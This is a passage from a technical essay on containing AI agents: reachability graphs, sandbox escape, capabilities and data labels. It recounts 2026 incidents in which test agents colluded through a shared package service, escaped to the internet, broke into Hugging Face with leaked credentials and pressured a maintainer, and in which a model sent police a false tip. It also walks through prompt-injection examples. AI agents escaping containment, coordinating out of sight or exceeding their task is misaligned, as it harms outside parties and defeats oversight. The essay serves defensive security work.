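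Cui begins with three tools that run the same kind of command. The first passes the agent's text to the command, the second replaces the text with a fixed value, and the third checks the text against a list of permitted values. A search for dangerous operations would flag all three. AgentSecGraph builds a small graph around each one, so a reviewer can see how they differ.

It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories. For 41.15% of them, it found evidence that an input exposed to the agent or the outside could influence the operation, and for 12.88% it found a possible safeguard. It found no evidence of what privileges any operation would have, because it doesn't infer which account a program will run under.

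Cui also reproduced 22 of the behaviours under controlled conditions. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards or restrictions prevented an attack in the other 20 in the conditions tested. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they are a good reason not to count each of ACaM's 1,800 paths as a vulnerability. In a separate comparison of nine cases, AgentSecGraph's graphs kept 91.1% of the relevant context, while a bare list of operations kept 20%. Cui designed the graphs to record that kind of context, so the result is weak evidence of how well they detect flaws. The analysis is also mostly local, so in the news example it would show the network request in `sync_prefs` but probably not that the token came from `get_news`.

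Xu and colleagues tested the assumption that anything entering a model can affect anything that comes out. They write a model call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is the fixed wording of the prompt, each p is an input that the program inserts, and o is the model M's reply. They collected 8,119 pairs of an input and a reply by reconstructing calls from real Python programs, and sorted the pairs using 25 labels. The labels reflect how much of the input survives, from an exact copy through a paraphrase or summary to a single score or no trace at all. They also reflect whether the reply is ordinary prose, structured data or something a computer can execute.

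Four of the labels mean that the input did not reach the output: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary ability, or refused on policy grounds. An input counts as reaching the output if it has at least one label outside these four. 93% of the inputs did, and the other 7% were fully blocked. Connecting every input to every output therefore only slightly overstates the links through a single call.

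The researchers then used the labels to predict whether an attacker's text could pass through a model and reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. On 353 cases that people had judged, PRISM reached an F1 score of 81.7%. A baseline that assumed everything gets through scored 47.5%, and the best model scored 62.8% when given the code and asked directly. It isn't clear how much the labels contributed, because PRISM also has a model trace the code that handles the reply, and the researchers did not test that step without the labels. PRISM also correctly classified the code before and after fixes for six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

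These labels are better used for deciding which paths to examine first than for deleting links. Three models assigned them by majority vote, and although two people who labelled 200 of the pairs largely agreed, Xu and colleagues accept that a wrong label could hide a real path. Each label also describes what happened with one plausible input, whereas an attacker can try many. In four of the 30 human-judged cases labelled "ignored", an attacker's text could still reach the dangerous operation. A refusal is even less reliable as a boundary, since Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the first versions of the exploits but failed to block subtler ones.

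mcp-sec-audit searches a server's code and tool descriptions for suspicious keywords and patterns. It can also run the server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record the commands, files and network connections that result. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the keyword search flagged both of those written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript, while running the servers flagged all nine.

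The test behind that perfect score included no safe servers, so it can't measure how often the program raises false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers had quite different flaws but received the same risk score, 60.7, which suggests that the program was reacting to something they had in common. In another test, on 491 samples of poisoned tools, it flagged 367, or 74.7%. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard also report a 100% detection rate, but it counts only samples that contained an indicator the program recognises.

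Huang, Tang and colleagues' program, MCP-FSD, uses a stricter test. It puts a fake credential outside the folders a tool should need, then tries to make the tool return the credential. It repeats the attack in a sandbox to check that the restriction blocks it, and runs an ordinary request to check that the tool still works. The researchers confirmed 150 cases of unintended file access this way.

They also describe a flaw in Anthropic's Git server that takes two calls to exploit. The first adds a file from outside the project to the set of pending changes, and the second displays those changes, including the file's contents. The first tool passes the file to an external library, so the tool's own code doesn't show everything that happens to the file. Running the two tools in sequence revealed the leak, but only because the researchers had thought to try it.

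## Allowing for links the agent can open itself

The graph so far contains only links that the company created or that a program found in the agent's code. A skilled agent may add its own links, and a search of the original graph would then find no path where one exists. This is a serious objection to reachability analysis, because the method's main attraction is that a finding of "no path" stays reliable whichever model the company installs.

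An agent might find a flaw in the software that confines it, or a password or key that somebody has left exposed. It might also persuade a person to do something it can't do itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw agents try this in July 2026 while it was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving it.

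AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. An analyst drawing a graph for those agents would have had little reason to include the maintainer, one of millions of people anyone can contact online.

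### Skill, time and the number of agents

Whether an agent can open a new link depends on the model's skill, so an analyst who has set aside that question has to return to it here.

To get through flawed software, an agent must find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, assessed these skills separately for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

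The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The jump in exploitation makes publicly known flaws more urgent in a reachability graph. An analyst can look up which of them remain unpatched on the systems around the agent, and shouldn't assume they will be hard to exploit. Flaws rated low severity matter too, since Epoch AI cites two companies that saw Mythos Preview combine minor flaws into a serious exploit. Unknown flaws are harder to allow for. The June review predates GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates how well current models find them.

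More time gives an agent more attempts, and so does running more agents. Suppose that one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw during a task. If 3,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

Each agent still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to use the flaw if the agents can't communicate, but if they can leave messages for one another, all 3,000 may be able to use what one of them found. Testing a single agent would therefore give little information about what a large group could reach.

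### Marking each link and searching twice

An analyst can allow for new links without predicting exactly how an agent would open them:

1. Add the systems and people near the agent that it isn't meant to reach, such as the machine it runs on, internal services and other copies of the agent.
2. Mark each possible link as *granted*, *blocked* or *assumed absent*. A link is blocked only if someone has tried to get past the control from the agent's position and failed. If a control exists on paper but nobody has tested it, the link is assumed absent.
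3. Search the graph using only the granted links.
4. Search again with the assumed links open as well.
5. Compare the results. Anything that appears only in the second search is safe only while the assumptions hold.

Suppose the support agent runs in a container, an isolated part of a larger machine, and another program on the same machine sends invoices. The analyst adds the machine and the billing database to the nine nodes already in the graph.

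| Possible link | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| model → notes | Granted | The agent appends to the file every day |
| machine ↔ billing database | Granted | The invoicing program needs it |
| model ↔ billing database | Blocked | An engineer tried to connect from the container last week, and the firewall refused |
| model ↔ machine | Assumed absent | Nobody has tried to break out of the container |
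| outbox → customer | Assumed absent | The mail server should wait for the approver, but nobody has checked that it does |

A search from the billing database over the granted links reaches only the machine. The second search reaches all ten other nodes, including the web and the partner company. The firewall test was sound, but it covered only the direct route. If the agent can break out of its container, it can send customers' payment details to any website.

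Because the mail server is untested, the approval may not limit the maximum completed effect. When the analyst deleted the approver from the original graph, the customer was no longer reachable from the cases. With the link from the outbox to the customer open, the customer is reachable even without the approver.

In a large company, the second search may connect almost everything to everything, which is not much help. The analyst can then rank the results by how many assumptions would have to fail. For a starting node s and a target t,

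c(t) = the smallest number of assumed links on any path from s to t

If c(t) is 0, the agent's granted links already lead to the target. If it is 1, a single failure is enough to open a path. If there is no path even with the assumed links open, tested controls alone block every path. Breadth-first search can calculate these counts if it is modified to put nodes reached over a granted link at the front of the queue and nodes reached over an assumed link at the back. It still takes time proportional to |V| + |E|.

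The count is 1 for payment details reaching the web. Links that depend on the same software should count as one assumption, because a single flaw may open them all.

The company then decides which counts to accept, based partly on the model's skill. A company that runs one copy of a weak model for a few minutes at a time might tolerate some targets with a count of 1. That would be unwise for a company that runs thousands of copies of a leading model for days.

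### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit known software flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through a shared service inside OpenAI's research environment that could fetch packages from outside.

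A graph of this deployment would have shown a granted link from each agent to the package service. The design wrongly assumed that agents in different sandboxes could not communicate and that the package service gave them no general internet access.

The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to communicate with each other. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had given them a shared credential for fetching packages, and in May some of them began using it to leave notes in the service. In one of the earliest notes, an agent asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from a task. OpenAI removed the credential in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that this second method needed only the minimal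 permissions for installing packages. As METR understands it, the service wasn't designed to isolate its users from each other.

An analyst could have found this link without knowing how skilled the models were. The service was shared storage, so the inventory should have listed who could write to it and who could read what they wrote.

The agents did need skill to reach the internet, finding previously unknown flaws that let them use the package service to contact outside addresses. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, and the agent then went through the package service. The controls worked on the route they covered, much like the firewall in front of the billing database. OpenAI concludes that restricting direct access isn't enough when agents can exploit shared services that provide "transitive paths" out.

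Once outside, agents found credentials that other people had left exposed, including 14 belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into parts of its production infrastructure between July 11 and 13. They also downloaded four private code repositories. None of those credentials would have appeared in an inventory of what OpenAI had given its agents.

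The number of agents also mattered, because the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. It did so partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

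Sharing also reduced the skill each agent needed. The internal model did most of the work, but an agent running GPT-5.6 reproduced one of the break-ins the internal model had worked out. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights there. A link that one agent opened can therefore stay open for later agents, including ones that could not have opened it themselves.

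The task and the time allowed influenced which agents looked for new links. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Someone assessing an agent should ask what it is likely to do when it can't finish its task, because that is when a new link would be most useful to it.

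OpenAI had some warning. In late June, its monitoring detected agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The package service failed on July 4 under heavy use by agents, and engineers discovered that somebody had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

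Anyone who had marked the link as blocked because of those three failures would have been wrong within two days. The mark should record who tested the control, how long they had and which model they used. A company should repeat the test when it installs a more skilled model or runs many more agents, even if the access it grants hasn't changed.

### Links that took little or no skill to use

Some unexpected links are open from the beginning. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but they had a live connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models didn't have to escape their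 environment before breaking into the outside systems. A test request from inside the environment should have revealed the connection.

Even afterwards, Anthropic had trouble establishing which runs had had internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including one of the four incidents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

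Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

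These cases involve different mistakes in the graph. The link-shortening case resembles the one with OpenAI's package service, because the limit covered the direct route but not an indirect one. The control on the restricted data belonged to someone else, so an analyst at Anthropic could not have vouched for it. The case with the form needed no new link.

That form was for sending tips to a police department. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and the police treated it as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according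 to the Anthropic report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

A tool that can operate a web page can usually submit a form on it, and the model needed no hacking skill to do this. If the inventory lists such a tool only as "visits web pages", the graph will include the link but won't show that the agent can use it to submit forms. After these cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

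Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had opened the internet link on purpose, so a better search for hidden links would not have prevented this. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

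### Whether better controls could have contained the agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the Hugging Face incident shows incomplete mediation, meaning that the reference monitor did not check every request that crossed the security boundary. OpenAI's controls restricted the agents' direct connections but did not stop unauthorised requests that the package service made for them. The paper also finds a failure of information-flow control, because the agents shared storage that they could all write to, and a failure of least privilege, because access meant for packages gave them much wider access to the network. This diagnosis is a reply to people who conclude from such incidents that containment is futile because a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it.

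This diagnosis fits the facts, but it would fit almost any escape. If an agent reaches something the policy forbids, some request must have avoided a proper check, so one can always say afterwards that the mediation was incomplete. The reply is useful only if engineers can close the gaps before a capable agent finds them.

There is some evidence that controls can stop an agent from opening new links. The message board depended on permissions that OpenAI had granted, so a different design could have prevented it. The network controls blocked a direct connection even from an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, which shows the value of a second, independent control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports a search through recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. Where the company had used its own sandbox software,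 it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. Models did use several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The search is only modest support, because it relied on automated monitors and doesn't show how hard the models tried to escape.

The repairs in early July are counterevidence. OpenAI's engineers knew the package service had been the way in and fixed the flaws they had found, but agents got through it again within two days. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that complete mediation is difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

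The incident shows that repairing known flaws in a complicated service is a poor way to contain skilled agents, but it doesn't show that containment is futile. An agent is much less likely to exploit a service that it can't contact, either directly or through another program. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from that research environment. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, and it is trying to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These measures reduce the number of links and increase the number of assumptions that have to fail before an agent can escape, though nobody has shown that they would hold against every future model.

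Controls on the model's behaviour would also have helped. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original rate. Roughly, that would still leave up to seven attackers out of 700. A single agent posted the 14 exposed credentials where all the others could use them, so a low rate is less reassuring when agents can communicate.

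### What formal verification can close

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, which can rule out whole classes of flaw. Specialists once needed years to verify a substantial program. Language models can now write many of the proofs, so a company has a realistic chance of verifying a small program that confines its agents.

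*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that engineers can in principle verify conventional security software this way, but not a language model acting as a guard, because no precise specification defines which actions the model should allow and when. A proof would have helped with only some of the links in the 2026 incidents.

| Link | Could a proof about the software have closed it? |
|---|---|
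| Agent to internet, through unknown flaws in the package service | Yes, if the proof covered every outside request that the service could make |
| Agent to the machine around its sandbox | Yes, if the proof covered the sandbox and the software beneath it |
| Agent to agent, through the package service | Only if the specification required the service to keep users apart |
| Evaluation to internet, through a misconfiguration | Not by itself, although a program could check the settings against a rule |
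| Agent to an outside account, through an exposed credential | No, because the account's service is meant to accept a valid credential |
| Agent to the maintainer of a software project | No, because the maintainer is free to approve the code |

The package service could have met its specification and still carried the agents' messages, unless somebody had thought to write down the requirement that users can't communicate. A proof also applies only to the version of the program that engineers verified, and it holds only if the hardware and any unverified software underneath work correctly.

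Verifying a large, general-purpose service would still be very hard. It would be easier to replace it with a small program that delivers packages from a fixed list and stores nothing that agents write, and then verify that program. For the support agent, the container is a better candidate for a proof than the firewall rule that an engineer has already tested, because only the container keeps customers' payment details from the web.

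## Granting access through capabilities and data labels

A firewall or a container can keep the support agent out of systems it was never meant to reach, but neither limits the access the company intended to give it. The agent's credential opens all 40,000 cases, although a typical task concerns one customer. Capability-based security replaces such a credential with references to specific resources. Information-flow control labels data and restricts where it may go after the agent has read it.

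### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that wrote debugging output to any file its user named. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had allowed it to write to any file there. That directory also held a file of the company's billing information. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

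The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate access at the prompting of someone who lacks that access. The compiler worked for both Tymshare and the user but could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

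Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have worked well, because its programmers could not know which sensitive files would later appear in the directory, and some users might have good reason to write there. But some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority, and the command did not cover access to things other than files.

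Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't supply it, so the compiler doesn't need to check the user's permissions.

### Access lists and ambient authority

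Most operating systems use access lists, which record who may do what with each file. In Lampson's access matrix, an access list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two are not just different ways of storing the same table, because the matrix shows who has access at one moment but not how programs request access or pass it on.

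| | Access list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What a program presents | The name of a resource | A reference to the resource |
| What the system checks | Whether the program's account is on the list | Whether the reference carries the right to do this |
| Who usually holds the access | A user account, and every program running under it | One running program |
| How access spreads | Someone edits the list | A holder sends a reference to a program it can already contact |

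A program that requests a file by name doesn't specify which permission it is relying on. Miller and colleagues call permission used this way ambient authority. In practice, a program can usually do whatever its user can, so a coding agent started from a developer's ordinary account can read the developer's private keys even when its task is to correct a spelling mistake.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small formal language to prove that capabilities and access lists differ. Access lists allow every step that the capability rules allow, and some that those rules forbid. With access lists, a program may hold a reference to something it isn't allowed to change, and the system blocks it only when it tries to make a change. The capability rules prevent the program from obtaining the reference.

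Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in the mid-1960s, before Hardy's accident, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a program in their design could create a subordinate program, grant it a capability with specified rights, and later take that capability away.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, sets out a strict version of the model, in which programs can affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

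- *Initial conditions*: Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- *Parenthood*: Bob creates Carol.
- *Endowment*: Alice holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob, and gives him that reference as she creates him.
- *Introduction*: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing her reference to Carol.

Bob can't guess a reference or look one up by name. A new link can therefore form only between programs already connected by a chain of references, or between a program and one it has just created. If no chain connects two groups of programs, none will ever form between them.

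This makes reach computable, which it isn't under the arbitrary rules that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied. An analyst draws a graph of the existing references and finds everything connected to the agent. As with active parties in the take-grant model, the direction of the links doesn't matter in the worst case, because a program that can send Bob a message could also send him every reference it holds.

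The result is often too pessimistic. Miller compares three sets:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA is Bob's actual authority, which no practical method can calculate. TA, which is easy to calculate, is the authority that the connections alone would permit. BA also accounts for how some of the programs behave, so it rules out more. Any target missing from BA or TA is also missing from EA.

Suppose the support agent can open a case only through a small tool, and the tool holds a reference to the whole database. Judging by the connections alone, the agent might reach all 40,000 cases, because the tool could pass on its reference. If the tool's code returns the text of one case and never passes on the reference, BA contains only that case. To check this, the analyst has to read a short piece of ordinary code, but can still assume the worst about the model.

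The calculation is valid only if programs have no other way to interact. Miller notes that Java doesn't meet this condition, because its programs can share certain variables without holding references to one another. An agent with a command line or open internet access is much further from meeting it, because it can look up files and machines by name.

### Narrowing access and taking it back

A program can give away less access than it has by putting another program in between. In a design that Redell published in 1974, Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol. Alice keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off, which ends access for Bob and anyone he has shared it with. A forwarder can also pass on only certain messages, such as read requests.

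Redell's design makes it possible to revoke access in a capability system, contrary to a common claim. It works only if Carol never includes a direct reference to herself in a reply. A stronger design, the membrane, wraps every reference that passes in either direction, and one switch disables them all. Neither design can take back information. If the company revokes the support agent's access to a case after the model has read it, the text may still be in the model's input or the notes.

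Forwarders also complicate the inventory. In Miller's example, a list of everyone with permission to use Carol would omit Bob, who has permission to use only the forwarder. Similarly, the case database's permission records would list the small tool but not the agent that uses it.

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) brought these ideas to FreeBSD, a Unix-family operating system. A program can enter "capability mode", which it can't leave and which any program it starts inherits. In this mode, it can't open a file by its full path and has to use file descriptors, the numbers Unix programs use to refer to open files. The operating system keeps the table that connects each number to a file, so a program can't forge a descriptor.

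Capsicum attaches a set of rights to a descriptor, chosen from about 60. Anyone making a new capability from an old one must choose

R_new ⊆ R_old

so a program can narrow its access before passing it on but can't widen it. A capability can also cover a directory. A program with one for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` inside that directory but can't use `../etc/passwd` to climb out of it. Watson and colleagues banned upward paths altogether, because two cooperating programs could have defeated a subtler check by moving directories while it ran.

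Existing programs needed only small changes. `tcpdump`, a network tool with a history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code and Google's Chromium browser about 100, whereas one of Chromium's other sandboxes took 22,000. Most of the relevant system calls became a few percent slower. Programmers still had to work out what each program needed to access before blocking everything else.

Hardy warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system can combine the disadvantages of both. Capsicum largely avoids this because a program in capability mode can no longer find files the older way. The same approach would fix Tymshare's compiler. A University of Texas lecture that shares Hardy's title, *The Confused Deputy*, describes a separate launcher that opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

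### The support agent as a confused deputy

Suppose a customer opens case 18,204 and hides an instruction in the message. It tells the agent to look up case 31,877 and put that customer's address in a web request. With the present credential, the attack goes as follows:

1. The harness adds the text of case 18,204 to the model's input.
2. The model follows the hidden instruction and requests case 31,877.
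3. The database checks the agent's credential, which covers every case, and returns the record.
4. The model requests a page on the attacker's site, with the address of the other customer in the link.

The agent used the company's authority on a record that a stranger chose, much as the user chose the file for Tymshare's compiler. The database can't detect the problem, because the same request would be proper in another task.

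Now suppose the harness starts each session with a reference to one case, and the tool for reading it takes no case number. The hidden instruction can still mention case 31,877, but the agent has no way to turn that number into a record. The attack fails at the second step even if the model tries to comply.

| What the hidden instruction requests | With a credential for all cases | With a reference to one case |
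|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's case | Works if the model complies | Fails |
| Send this case to a website | Works if the model complies | Works if the model complies |
| Put false information in the notes | Works if the model complies | Works if the model complies |
| Draft a misleading reply | Works if the model complies and the approver misses it | Works if the model complies and the approver misses it |

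The reference reduces the possible leak in one session from 40,000 cases to one. The attacker wrote part of that case, so they may gain little by stealing it unless it also contains staff comments or account details. An agent that compares complaints needs more than one reference, so the number each task needs is a separate decision.

An agent can also misuse references it properly holds. Suppose a manager asks the support agent to compare two cases, and the harness supplies references to both. A hidden instruction in one case could lead the model to copy private details from the other into a reply. The attacker would not need to name the other case, because the agent already has a reference to it.

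Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack. Capabilities block many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the resource, but not all those in which the attacker influences the deputy less directly. Such indirect influence is normal for a language model. The researchers found restrictions on programs that would make capabilities sufficient, but these made their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative was to track where each value came from, which is the purpose of data labels.

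### Keeping the reference outside the model

In an operating system like FreeBSD, a reference is hard to steal because the system stores it separately from ordinary data, but a model's input has no separate place to store one. If the harness puts a secret key or a private link in the prompt, the model can copy it into a reply or a web address, and anyone who receives the key or link can use it.

Boebert's 1984 argument against capabilities concerned this weakness. He imagined a program with low security clearance that writes one of its own capabilities into a shared file. A program with high clearance reads the file and uses the capability to pass secrets down. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only where the system can't distinguish a capability from other data. Most capability systems can make that distinction, but it is lost when a capability is placed in a prompt as text.

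Using secret strings to grant access can be reasonable when the programs that hold them are written to protect them. Miller's own system uses an unguessable number to refer to an object on another machine, and a program can learn the number only if a holder shares it. But a model holding the number might disclose it to anyone who words the request cleverly.

The harness should therefore keep the real reference and give the model a label such as "case A". Someone who has only the label can't open the case, just as a Unix file descriptor such as 4 is meaningless outside the program whose table contains it. The harness also has to discard the label when the session ends, or a later session might use it for the wrong record.

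An agent may still be able to reach secrets that are kept out of its prompt. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record. The value is the server's access credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it in the record. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, and the agent may have permission for both.

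### Passing access from one agent to another

An agent often divides a task among other agents, which may divide their parts further. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that authority then has to pass along a chain of agents, any of which an attacker could target. If each agent forwards its own credential, the last one has as much access as the first.

A delegation token is a narrower credential made for one part of the job. One kind, called a macaroon, lets any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The issuer has a secret key k and computes a signature for the token's identifier:

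s₀ = H(k, identifier)

H is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. To add a restriction c₁, such as "case 18,204 only", the holder computes

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

and passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove c₁, because that would require s₀. The issuer knows k, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

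A macaroon is still a string that an agent could leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore combines narrowing with other conditions, including who may hold the token, for what purpose, where data may go and how many times agents may delegate it further. It also records which token each new token came from, so that revoking one can also revoke those derived from it. These conditions are meant to catch an agent that gives its helper more access than the agent itself has, reuses an expired grant, or sends data to a permitted destination after losing the right to do so.

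Zhang and colleagues' program, AGATE, ties a person's approval to one session and to the exact tool and arguments that the person saw. The approval also expires and covers a limited number of uses. If the agent changes the recipient of a payment, it needs a new approval. AGATE accepts approvals only from the harness, so a document claiming that a manager has approved the payment has no effect. AGATE does not stop a harmful request that the person approves.

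### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as programs combine it. A simple label has two parts, the set S of sources that the data came from and the set R of people or systems that may read it. When a program combines two values, the result gets

S = S₁ ∪ S₂ and R = R₁ ∩ R₂

so it counts as coming from every source, and only someone allowed to read both values may read it. A tool may send the result to a destination only if that destination is in R.

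Suppose only the company's staff and the customer are allowed to read case 18,204. The agent has permission to write to the notes, so an ordinary access check would let it copy the case there. A label check would block the copy, because the nightly job sends the notes to the partner company, which isn't allowed to read the case. Whoever writes the rule has to know about the nightly job, which they would find in the reachability graph.

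CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to apply this to agents. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are labels that record a value's sources and permitted readers. They don't grant access as Hardy's do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two models. If a member of staff asked such a system to answer case 18,204, it would work as follows:

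1. A planning model reads the request but not the case. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the case, extracts the customer's question, drafts an answer and puts it in the outbox.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where the program needs something from the text of the case, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the result with its labels.
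4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that can check the labels on the arguments.

A hidden instruction in the case reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the extracted question or the draft, but it can't add a web request to the program. The labels protect against a different attack, in which the planned steps stay the same but the attacker changes a value, such as the address a reply goes to.

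*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Much of this protection comes from CaMeL's design rather than the model's resistance to planted instructions, but it depends on someone writing suitable policies for each tool.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

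Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a manager tells an agent to follow the instructions in an email, the plan depends on the email's contents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the two-model design to agents that operate a computer's screen, states that the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model has no control over which steps the agent takes. Even then, an attacker may be able to manipulate the data within a planned step. For example, if the plan includes opening the link to an invoice, a hostile page could present the wrong link as the invoice.

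*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter can also give a value the wrong label. Suppose a program sets `refund` to "yes" and then changes it to "no" if a case contains the word "duplicate". If the word is missing, the line that makes the change never runs, so the interpreter leaves `refund` labelled as trusted even though its value depends on what the customer wrote. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little about a case, but it could be enough to release a payment.

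Retries can also leak private data. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether an attempt fails may depend on private data, so repeated failures can reveal information about it a little at a time. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and offers a formal language with such a proof.

Later work extends the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts it to several cooperating agents and proves some properties of the result, but the new version still has the interpreter's problem with branches. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make programs hard to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan in advance.

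### Labels that spread to everything

Because a language model mixes everything in its input, it is safest to assume that its output carries every label from that input. Suppose the support agent reads two customers' cases in one session. Each case is labeled as readable by staff and that case's customer, so only staff may read output that combines the two. The agent can no longer reply to either customer, even with a message that contains nothing private. If it has also read a web page, all its later output counts as untrusted.

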